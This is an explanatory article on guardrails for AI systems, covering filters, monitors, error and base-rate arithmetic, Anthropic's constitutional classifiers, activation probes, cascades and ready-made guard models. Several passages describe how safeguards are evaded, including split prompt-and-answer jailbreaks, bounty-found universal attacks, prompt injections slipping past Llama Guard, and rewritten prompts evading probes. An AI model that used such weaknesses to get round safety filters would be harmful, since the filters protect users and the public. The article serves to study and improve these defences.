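# Guardrails around AI systems: what they cover and how they fail

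## What protective layers do and what they are judged on

A guardrail in artificial intelligence is software that engineers put around a learned system to stop harmful inputs, outputs or actions without changing the system itself. A learned system, such as a chatbot or the driving software of a robotaxi, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Guardrails are also called safety wrappers or, more neutrally, protective layers. The model or controller inside a protective layer is called the guarded system.

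Llama Guard, a classifier published by Meta, is a filter, meaning a layer that reads inputs or outputs and blocks or passes them. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes how it sorts users' prompts and a language model's answers into fixed categories of harm, such as self-harm or hate speech, and blocks or flags whatever falls into one. Anthropic runs its own filters, called constitutional classifiers, mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

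A monitor raises an alarm and leaves the response to something else. AlignmentCheck, also from Meta, monitors agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. It gives a second language model the user's request and the agent's steps so far, and has that model judge whether the newest step serves an aim that did not come from the user. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests AlignmentCheck on recordings of finished sessions, with each alert going to a human analyst. Used this way, the monitor can identify a hijacked session but cannot prevent one.

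A shield replaces or corrects an action before the guarded system carries it out. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and intervenes if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Google DeepMind (2018) described an earlier example in a data centre, where a neural network chose new cooling settings every five minutes and the local control system checked them against its own safety constraints before applying them. Many shields in robotics also have a fallback, a simpler backup controller that takes over after an alarm.

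Ramnauth and colleagues argue that better training is not enough on its own because it gives only statistical assurance. Training examples are a sparse sample of an effectively unlimited space of interactions, so training improves average behaviour but gives little assurance about any particular case. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attempts to get past the safeguards succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only its safety training, and 4.4% of the time once the company's first filters were added. A separate layer is also easier to update, because its rules can be changed without retraining the guarded system.

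Waymo also argues that a single network that turns raw pixels into steering commands is hard to understand, so its failures are hard to anticipate. The company has an interest in making this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) pointed out that the safety standards Waymo recommends favour a firm with its head start, and Waymo's post gives no figures for what its validation layer catches. The argument still seems sound, but Llama Guard is itself a language model, and Waymo calls its validation layer "AI-based". A learned layer has the same statistical weakness as the system it surrounds, so somebody has to measure how often it errs.

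### Counting the errors

In this example, a filter gives each of 1,000 requests one of three scores, and 100 of the requests are harmful. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 790 | 1.25% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The threshold is the score at or above which the layer acts. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter stops 80 requests. It lets through 40 harmful requests, called misses or false negatives, for a miss rate of 40%. Twenty of the stopped requests are harmless. These false alarms, or false positives, make up 2.2% of the 900 harmless requests. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces misses to 10 but raises false alarms to 110, or 12.2%.

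Each such pair of miss rate and false-alarm rate is called an operating point. Between the first and the second, the operator only chose a different trade-off, and the filter itself did not improve. An operator can also add a safety margin by deliberately blocking requests that are very likely harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. For this table, AUROC is 0.92. It measures ranking and doesn't depend on which threshold an operator chooses, so it is the same for the operator who misses 40 harmful requests and the one who misses 10.

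Calibration is how well a stated probability matches the observed frequency. If the scores above are meant as probabilities, the filter is badly calibrated, because only 75% of the requests scored 0.9 and 25% of those scored 0.5 are harmful. Relabelling the scores as 0.75, 0.25 and 0.0125 would make the filter perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 requests, but it would not change the AUROC or the available operating points.

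Accuracy, the share of all requests that the filter gets right, is a poor guide. It is 94% at the higher threshold and 88% at the lower one. A filter that passes everything scores 90%, so accuracy ranks it above the lower threshold, which catches nine harmful requests in ten. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) similarly warns that when most cases are harmless, correct answers on them can keep accuracy high despite many misses. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 75% at the higher threshold and 45% at the lower. But as *TRACE* (2026) notes about guardrail models, a model can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of what is unsafe.

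### Two meanings of wide coverage

A vendor who claims wide coverage may mean that the layer checks for many kinds of hazard or that it catches a large share of the hazards that reach it. Using "coverage" only for the share caught and "scope" for the range of hazards checked is clearer.

A filter can catch far fewer violations of one kind than of another while blocking about the same share of harmless cases. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested the filter Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of violations and on prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an agent reads. The filter caught 85% of the curated violations while blocking 9% of harmless cases. It caught only 54% of the injections while blocking 10% of harmless cases. The paper's explanation is that a taxonomy of harmful content carries over only partly to breaches of an agent's policy.

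*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a subtler gap, using a rule that counts an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. Two of the three safety classifiers tested had never been trained on such a rule. Lowering the threshold is a poor fix, because when scores carry little information about the rule, a lower threshold will mostly produce more false alarms.

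Ramnauth and colleagues see a general trade-off in which guardrails with broader scope tend to have weaker enforcement. A moderation model can classify any sentence, but with no guarantee that the classification is right. A check that a planned path stays within a car's braking distance can come close to a proof, but it checks only that one property.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an operator receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and runs a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. The filter stops 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms are correct.

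The general formula, with π for the share of cases that are harmful, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate, is

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

When π is tiny, false alarms far outnumber correct detections unless F is also tiny. Raising detection from 95% to 100% increases precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% increases it to about 49%.

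Neglecting π is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works out its consequences for alarms on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that misses no intrusions needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are true, and Axelsson believed the officer on duty would learn to ignore them. That was his judgement, and he also assumed the intrusion rate, but the arithmetic applies to any rare hazard.

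Twenty-seven years later, researchers still test detectors under conditions that conceal the problem. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then recomputed results for rarer attacks. One of their own detectors, with a respectable AUROC of 0.879, had a precision of 0.076 when 2% of sessions were attacks, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. That precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 when they changed only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from an attack. AlignmentCheck, running on an open model, had an AUROC of 0.930 but a precision of only 0.096 at the same attack rate.

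AUROC does not reflect any of this because it compares harmful cases with harmless ones regardless of how many there are of each. The base rate can even change which product is the better choice. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which studied detectors of AI-generated images, an ensemble of detectors had 9.4 times the false-alarm rate of a single detector. When 1% of the images in the stream were synthetic, the ensemble's precision was 0.13 and the single detector's was 0.57.

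How much a precision under 1% matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the filter only refuses the request, one harmless request in a hundred is refused, which is annoying but perhaps tolerable. If every alarm goes to an analyst, someone has to read 10,094 files to find the 95 that were flagged correctly. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly argues that fraud detection can justify more false alarms when an alarm triggers a callback before a large bank transfer than when it blocks a routine call. Checking only at such high-value moments can also raise the base rate, and therefore precision.

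### Brittle failure and silent failure

A layer's failure is brittle when a small change in input, model or setting stops the layer from working. A failure is silent when the layer stops protecting, or intervenes needlessly, and nothing alerts the operator or user. An outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, shows that each kind of failure can occur without the other.

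Cloudflare runs a machine-learning model that scores every request for signs of automation, so that customers can block bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that lists the model's input features and pushed it past a built-in limit of 200 features. The bot module crashed on the newer version of the company's traffic software, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages (Cloudflare, 2025).

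The company's email filter meanwhile lost a source of data on the reputation of internet addresses. Spam detection became less accurate, but recipients had no sign of it because mail kept arriving as usual. This failure was silent but hardly brittle, since detection got worse without stopping. For customers on the older traffic software, the failure was both silent and brittle. They saw no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero, and customers with rules against bots would have turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors.

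The newer software failed closed, meaning it stopped everything when it broke; a layer that fails open lets everything pass. There was also a common-cause failure, in which several layers fail together because they share a weakness. Cloudflare's login service and its check for human visitors both depended, directly or indirectly, on the same traffic software. Even a visible failure can be misdiagnosed. An automated test detected the problem within minutes, but the engineers at first suspected an attack and needed about two hours to become confident that the file was to blame.

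### The criteria that compete

Axelsson's paper opens with an early list of demands on an intrusion detector: effectiveness, efficiency, ease of use, security, interoperability and transparency, by which he meant how much the system burdens the organisation that installs it. For a layer around a learned system, the criteria that pull against one another in every design are these:

- Coverage, for each kind of hazard in scope.
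- False alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic, together with computing costs, limited how far its predecessor could go into use.
- How failure shows itself: loudly or silently, open or closed, all at once or by degrees.
- Delay. Waymo finds that models which reason over images and language are too slow for real-time control, so the most thoughtful check available may arrive after the car has had to act.
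- Running cost. Anthropic puts the extra computing for its first filters at 23.7% and for their successors at about 1%, largely because a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, now screens all traffic first.
- Simplicity. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that heavy layering adds delay and friction, and that many of the added checks are themselves learned and make errors.
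- Openness to those affected: whether a person whose request the layer stopped can find out that it did, and why, and object. People disagree about what counts as safe, which makes this more than a courtesy, though a detailed explanation can also help someone who wants to evade the rule.

Improving one of these usually makes another worse. A second check may catch more hazards, but it takes time and money and adds another part that can fail.

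### What an average leaves out

A single score for the first two criteria depends on the mix of requests in the test set and can hide brittle failure. Llama Guard 3 would have a coverage of about 82% on a test set with nine content violations for every injection, and about 70% on an even split. Neither figure is its coverage of content violations or of injections. Suppose another filter catches 97% of harmful requests in ordinary form and none after some trivial change of format. If the changed format makes up 2% of the test set, the filter scores 95%, the same as one that catches 95% of everything. Someone looking for the gap will send all their requests in the changed format, and the filter will catch none of them.

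Abbasi and colleagues found a real case of this when they varied the share of an agent's tool calls that involved tools familiar from training. The ranking of the detectors reversed when that share fell below about 50%, because unfamiliar tools produced inputs that the detectors' training had not covered. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a layer was fitted on and those it handles in use. One type of detector reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the researchers trained and tested it on the same benchmark, but did no better than chance on that benchmark after training on a different one.

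Averages over time can also hide major disruptions. Cloudflare's main disruption lasted about three hours and ten minutes, or 0.04% of a year, so a yearly availability figure of 99.96% would still look good.

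## Building a filter for a language model

A filter for a language model begins as a written list of what it should block and what it should allow. Anthropic calls its list a constitution, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built a filter from a constitution about chemical weapons. The constitution restricts activities such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and permits related but harmless ones such as explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medications. The researchers consider the permitted categories essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests, since training a filter only on what to block gives it little indication of what to allow.

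A narrow scope makes such a list easier to write. Qwen3Guard, a family of filters from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers nine categories, from violence to copyright violation, and people disagree about where several of them begin. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a third label, "controversial", that the team added between safe and unsafe to handle this disagreement. The team trained models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, which made some stricter than others, and gave the new label to examples that the models classified differently. Operators can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial cases as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them as safe.

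Anthropic and the Qwen team both build their rules into the filter during training, so adding a rule usually requires retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a filter that instead reads the rules each time it runs. The operator supplies a written policy along with the text to check, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts on cheating and revise it without retraining anything. OpenAI says that the model is slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. In an internal test that required the right label under several policies at once, the larger version scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The test is harsh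 because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong, but a score under 50% is still a reason to be cautious about using many rules at once.

### Turning rules into examples

Real requests for help with chemical weapons are rare, so Anthropic generates its training examples. Sharma and colleagues start with a language model that has not been trained to refuse. It writes requests for every category in the constitution, then a harmful and a harmless answer to each. A second model removes any refusals. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples, add known styles of attack, and have a model invent more. They chose not to use customers' conversations, so they also add a large pool of harmless requests collected from contractors.

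The Qwen team used more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and some synthetic. Many came in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the filter would not learn to flag the word "make". For much of the data, several Qwen models voted on the label. On a set that people had labelled, their votes reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and coverage) above 0.9. That is decent agreement, but the filter would still learn from some wrong labels, so the team ran a further round of corrections.

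Pairing doesn't fully solve the problem of misleading words. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The largest Qwen3Guard model got 80% of them right, so it would have blocked about one in five. Llama Guard 4 got 93% right. These prompts are much harder to classify than ordinary traffic, and the researchers were promoting a rival filter, but the test does show which kind of harmless prompt filters tend to block.

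### What the filter reads

A filter that checks only the prompt can stop a request before the model uses any computing power on an answer, but it has to predict what the answer will contain. A filter that checks only the answer can evaluate the actual text, but it lacks the context of the user's request. Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

Later testing showed that attackers could evade this design by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own, but these attacks also reduced the model's performance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The difference worried Anthropic's researchers because it suggested that someone could find an attack that reduces performance even less.

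The researchers responded with the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the model's answer against it, a batch of tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). Text that looks harmless alone may look harmful next to the question that produced it. The researchers needed no special training method because their existing prompt classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the 2025 design because a larger model had to read every answer.

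Showing a filter the prompt can also bias its verdict on the answer. When a model refuses a dangerous request, the exchange contains alarming words but no harmful help. Lek and colleagues tested how much prompts affect verdicts on answers and found that WildGuard, another published filter, changed its decision in roughly 30% of cases. Filters with separate instructions for judging prompts and answers mostly avoided this.

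### Stopping an answer midway

Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it. Checking the complete answer before displaying it makes the user wait, and checking it afterwards may be too late to keep harmful text off the screen. Streaming filters check the text as it appears. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that rates the partial text after every token, with one output for safety and another for the category of harm. The Qwen team reports only a modest loss of accuracy compared with the version that checks complete answers.

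Streaming makes a filter more likely to flag a safe answer by mistake. The evaluation in *NExT-Guard* (2026) follows the usual rule that an answer counts as unsafe if the filter triggers at any point, so a 1,000-token answer gives the filter about 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm. These chances aren't independent, but the risk of a false alarm still rises with the length of the answer.

The software that stops the text matters as well. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, one participant appeared to have beaten the filter on every question, but a bug had let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter flagged the answer. OpenAI sometimes accepts this kind of lag on purpose, running its slow reasoning filter alongside the conversation and intervening if the filter finds something.

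### Sending only doubtful cases to the expensive filter

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a capable classifier on all of them wastes compute. In a cascade, a small first-stage classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better second stage that uses more compute. The first stage can have many false alarms because it doesn't block any requests.

The second stage of Anthropic's first cascade was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The first stage cost about a third as much to run and escalated about 10% of traffic to the second. If the second stage costs one unit per exchange, the cascade costs 43 units per 100 exchanges (33 for the first stage and 10 for the second), compared with 100 units for running the second stage on everything. The complete system was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. Much of that saving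 came from newer models and better engineering, which had already made the second stage three times cheaper on its own.

The weak point is that whatever the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage escalates a share D₁ of harmful exchanges and the second stops a share D₂ of those it receives, then

coverage = D₁ × D₂.

Suppose 1,000 harmful exchanges arrive, D₁ is 95% and D₂ is 98%. The first stage misses 50 and the second misses 19, so the cascade stops 931. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 950. Raising D₁ to 99% without changing the second stage would raise it to about 970, but the first stage would escalate more exchanges.

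Anthropic set its first threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests. This suggests that D₁ is high for similar attacks. D₁ could be much lower for an unfamiliar kind of attack, and the system wouldn't reveal the misses, because the better classifier runs only on what the first stage flags.

OpenAI uses a different first stage for biology and self-harm. A small classifier checks whether a conversation touches on the subject, and if it does, a reasoning model looks for violations. Subject matter is probably easier to recognise than bad intent, so this classifier may miss less, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as biology homework, to the reasoning model, which uses more computing. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches.

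### Reading the guarded model's activations

The first stage that takes the least computation avoids running a second language model. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer. A probe that reads the guarded model's activations adds almost no computation, because the model has already produced them. Anthropic's researchers estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

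The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe's raw score, or logit, is

zₜ = w·ψₜ + b,

and the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful is

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ)).

A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, 4 means 98%, and −4 means 2%. Anthropic's probe uses activations from all layers, which worked better than using fewer.

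Single tokens can produce wild scores, so during training the researchers average the logits over the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, with m = M.

Averaging the probe's scores over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 12, the average is −3 and the probability stays below 5%. The token that scored 12 would have given a probability above 99.99% on its own. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

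Training a streaming probe raises another difficulty. The labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to make a judgement at every token. Imagine two answers that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% during the shared opening, since half of the examples with that opening carry the harmful label. Anthropic's researchers instead weight each token's error by

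weightₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄ₛ/τ),

where the sum runs over every position s in the exchange and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. A passage with an average logit of 4 then counts almost 3,000 times as much as one at −4. The probe can give the harmless opening a low score at little cost, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty.

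On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe did nearly as well as the Haiku-based classifier and better than the smaller one, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe makes different mistakes. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used for testing, which slightly inflates the results, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier.

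The final system, which Anthropic built around Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe as its first stage. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

The probe therefore influences the outcome twice, first by determining whether an exchange is escalated and then by contributing to the final score. Suppose an exchange scores −2 on the probe, just enough for escalation, and 2 on the classifier, and the system refuses anything with a final score above 0 (these numbers are invented). The final score is −0.2, so the exchange passes even though the classifier's score corresponds to an 88% chance of harm. A low probe score can also prevent the system from refusing a harmless exchange that the classifier wrongly scores as harmful.

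### How well the filters withstood human attackers

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each design, with rewards of up to $35,000. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded the answers against checklists derived from what an unguarded model would write. The researchers counted a high-risk failure when one method produced answers scoring at least half as high as the unguarded model's on more than five of the eight questions.

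| System | Running cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk failures | Failures per million queries (95% interval) | Refusals on production traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 0.036% |
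| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 0.050% |

The failure counts are small, and the intervals show how much chance could have affected them. The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. Thirteen observed failures are compatible with an expected number between 6.9 and 22.2, and two failures with one between 0.24 and 7.2. Per query, the exchange classifier's interval covers nearly all of the older design's interval.

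Anthropic says that the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half. The observed rates did fall by that much, but if the two designs were equally weak, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the fifteen failures about 25% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the newer designs combined. They had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and a split at least that favourable would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time.

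Even this comparison is confounded, because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the cascade, and the guarded models differed too. One skilled participant can also produce several related failures, which would make the true intervals wider than these.

Participants found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions from the older design, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none on the cascade. A footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* says that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal attacks on the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was therefore a poor guide to what more determined attackers could do.

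The final system had one high-risk failure in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and that failure took 30 hours to find. By the definition of a high-risk failure, the attack got answers to six or seven of the eight questions. Anthropic says that nobody found a universal attack, meaning one that got answers to all eight at the required level of detail. But the paper elsewhere defines a universal attack as one that works on a majority of the questions, which this attack did. The result is still good for a filter that uses so little compute, though the fact that nobody found an attack that works on all eight questions is not something I would take as evidence that none exists.

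Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 original's 0.38%, which overstates the improvement. When its researchers rebuilt the original design for these tests, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the cascade before it. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of shadow deployment in December 2025, when the filter scored live traffic without affecting users, and includes every exchange it would have refused, rightly or wrongly. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

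### Long inputs

Anthropic's comparison of probes and classifiers on recorded attacks cut every exchange off at 20,000 tokens, but some models accept a million. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes at such lengths. The probes were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They read only the prompt, and most were trained only on short prompts.

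| Filter | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

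The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 and the other 899,900 score −2, the average is −1.9987, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still misses the harmful part if there is enough surrounding text. A test set of short prompts would not reveal this failure.

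Training on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much. The researchers preferred to change how the probe combines its scores. Their design takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the result. Taking a maximum risks false alarms, since a longer prompt offers more chances for a stray high score. One variant that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed no long attacks but blocked 82% of long harmless prompts.

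These results also show how much a cascade depends on its first stage. If the ordinary attention probe were the gate, at the threshold used in the table, the cascade could stop at most 12% of the long attacks, however good its second stage. A real gate would have a lower threshold and miss fewer attacks, but how many fewer depends on how far the probe's scores have fallen on long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that first scores each prompt with a probe. It passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars are wide. The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, so an operator with other priorities might rank the designs differently.

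The windowed probe was still weak against evasion. It missed 42% of harmful prompts that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Google has deployed probes for Gemini that were informed by this work. The researchers did not test probes that read every layer, as Anthropic's does, so their figures for long prompts may not carry over to Anthropic's system.

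### Ready-made guard models

An operator who rents a language model from another company usually can't read its activations, which rules out a probe. The operator can instead use a guard model, a separate language model already trained as a filter. Meta's current Llama Guard, described in *llama-guard-4-12b*, has 12 billion parameters and accepts both text and images. Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and supports 119 languages and dialects. gpt-oss-safeguard is larger, with versions of about 20 and 120 billion parameters, and accepts only text.

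Published scores are an unreliable basis for choosing a filter model. In Meta's in-house tests, whose results NVIDIA reproduces on its page for the model, Llama Guard 4 caught between 41% and 69% of unsafe outputs, depending on the language and the number of images, with false-alarm rates of 3% to 11%. Meta presents it as equal to or better than Llama Guard 3. Lek and colleagues found the reverse on public test sets, where the new version had an average F1 of 75.8 and the old one 78.1. The Qwen team's tests also favour the old version. All of these testers had a product or method to promote, but two rivals reaching the same result on overlapping public data is reason enough to test both versions before upgrading.

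The Qwen team's average F1 of 90.0 for the largest Qwen3Guard model on English prompts also needs correcting. That figure is ahead of the 87.0 for its closest competitor, PolyGuard, but the team got it by picking whichever of the strict and loose modes scored better on each test set. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers in advance. With one mode used throughout, the model averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, both slightly below PolyGuard. The modes can differ much more on a single test set. On one collection of real chatbot prompts, the model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, while on another test set it scored 15 points higher in strict mode.

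## Building a monitor for unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A filter checks for harms that someone has listed in advance, but many failures of a learned system are ones nobody listed. For example, a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft's camera may fail in fog, at an unusual airport, or on an ordinary image for no obvious reason. To catch such failures, engineers add a monitor that computes a doubt score for each case and raises an alarm when the score is too high.

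Developers building a monitor first have to decide whether its score should flag unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs. Unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution, differ from the guarded system's training data. Wrong outputs can occur even when the input is ordinary.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Many researchers test monitors on unfamiliar inputs, assuming that a model is reliable on data like its training data and unreliable elsewhere. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that this is a poor stand-in for catching errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right,

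scope = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) the correct one. An ideal monitor raises an alarm on everything outside this set and nothing inside it.

Familiar inputs and correctly handled inputs only partly overlap. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photos, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that flagged every brightened photo would have rejected about four correct answers for each error. The classifier also got 6.3% of the unaltered photos wrong, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs isn't designed to flag those. There is also no natural point at which a brightened photo becomes unfamiliar, so whoever builds the test has to pick one.

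The researchers then asked how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would help. They paired familiar image collections with unfamiliar ones, which contained new kinds of object, distorted photos or images altered by an attacker. With two networks, this gave 54 scenarios. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that flagged only those. With new kinds of object, which the classifier can't get right, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the scenarios. With distorted and attacked images, it missed more errors and also flagged many correct answers.

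The 7% probably understates the problem, because that figure depends on how many test images are unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier mislabels 6% of familiar images and every image of a new kind of object. If half of 20,000 images show new objects, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. If only 1% show new objects, it catches 200 of 1,388, or 14%.

The goal also affects which monitor looks best. Among six real monitors, the one that caught the most errors did not catch the most unfamiliar inputs. That monitor draws boxes around the training activations and flags anything outside them. Fitting the boxes only to training examples that the network got right raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%.

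Later researchers have mostly accepted the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong outputs, whatever the input. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs did worse at detecting failures. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) objects to testing the two abilities separately, since a deployed system faces both problems.

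*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, 2026) restores a role for detectors of unfamiliar inputs. It describes three checks around a runway detector. Before the network runs, one check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path in the system's specification, and another compares the image's brightness, saturation and two other properties with the training images. A third examines the network's internal values afterwards. Fog doesn't change the aircraft's position, so only the second and third checks could detect it. This division makes sense because engineers can use an early alarm to see what is unusual about a case, and they can verify a simple rule about position. The whole arrangement still has to be judged by the errors it stops.

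### Four ways to score doubt

The score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities that a classifier already produces. If the most likely class gets 97%, the doubt is 3%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this score remains competitive with newer ones, but that all of them can fail badly. A classifier has to divide 100% among the classes it knows, so a network trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane "dog" with high probability. The researchers tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, with thresholds that let 95% of familiar photos pass. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar photos passed too.

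The top probability can also be low for a familiar photo, for instance when it shows several objects and more than one label is right. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but an operator who wants to catch errors may want an alarm on an ambiguous photo. Their language test may also count correct answers as failures. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another let through over 95% of examples from a second collection, SNLI, which poses the same task, so the model may have got many of them right.

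Another score measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training examples. A common version is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ,

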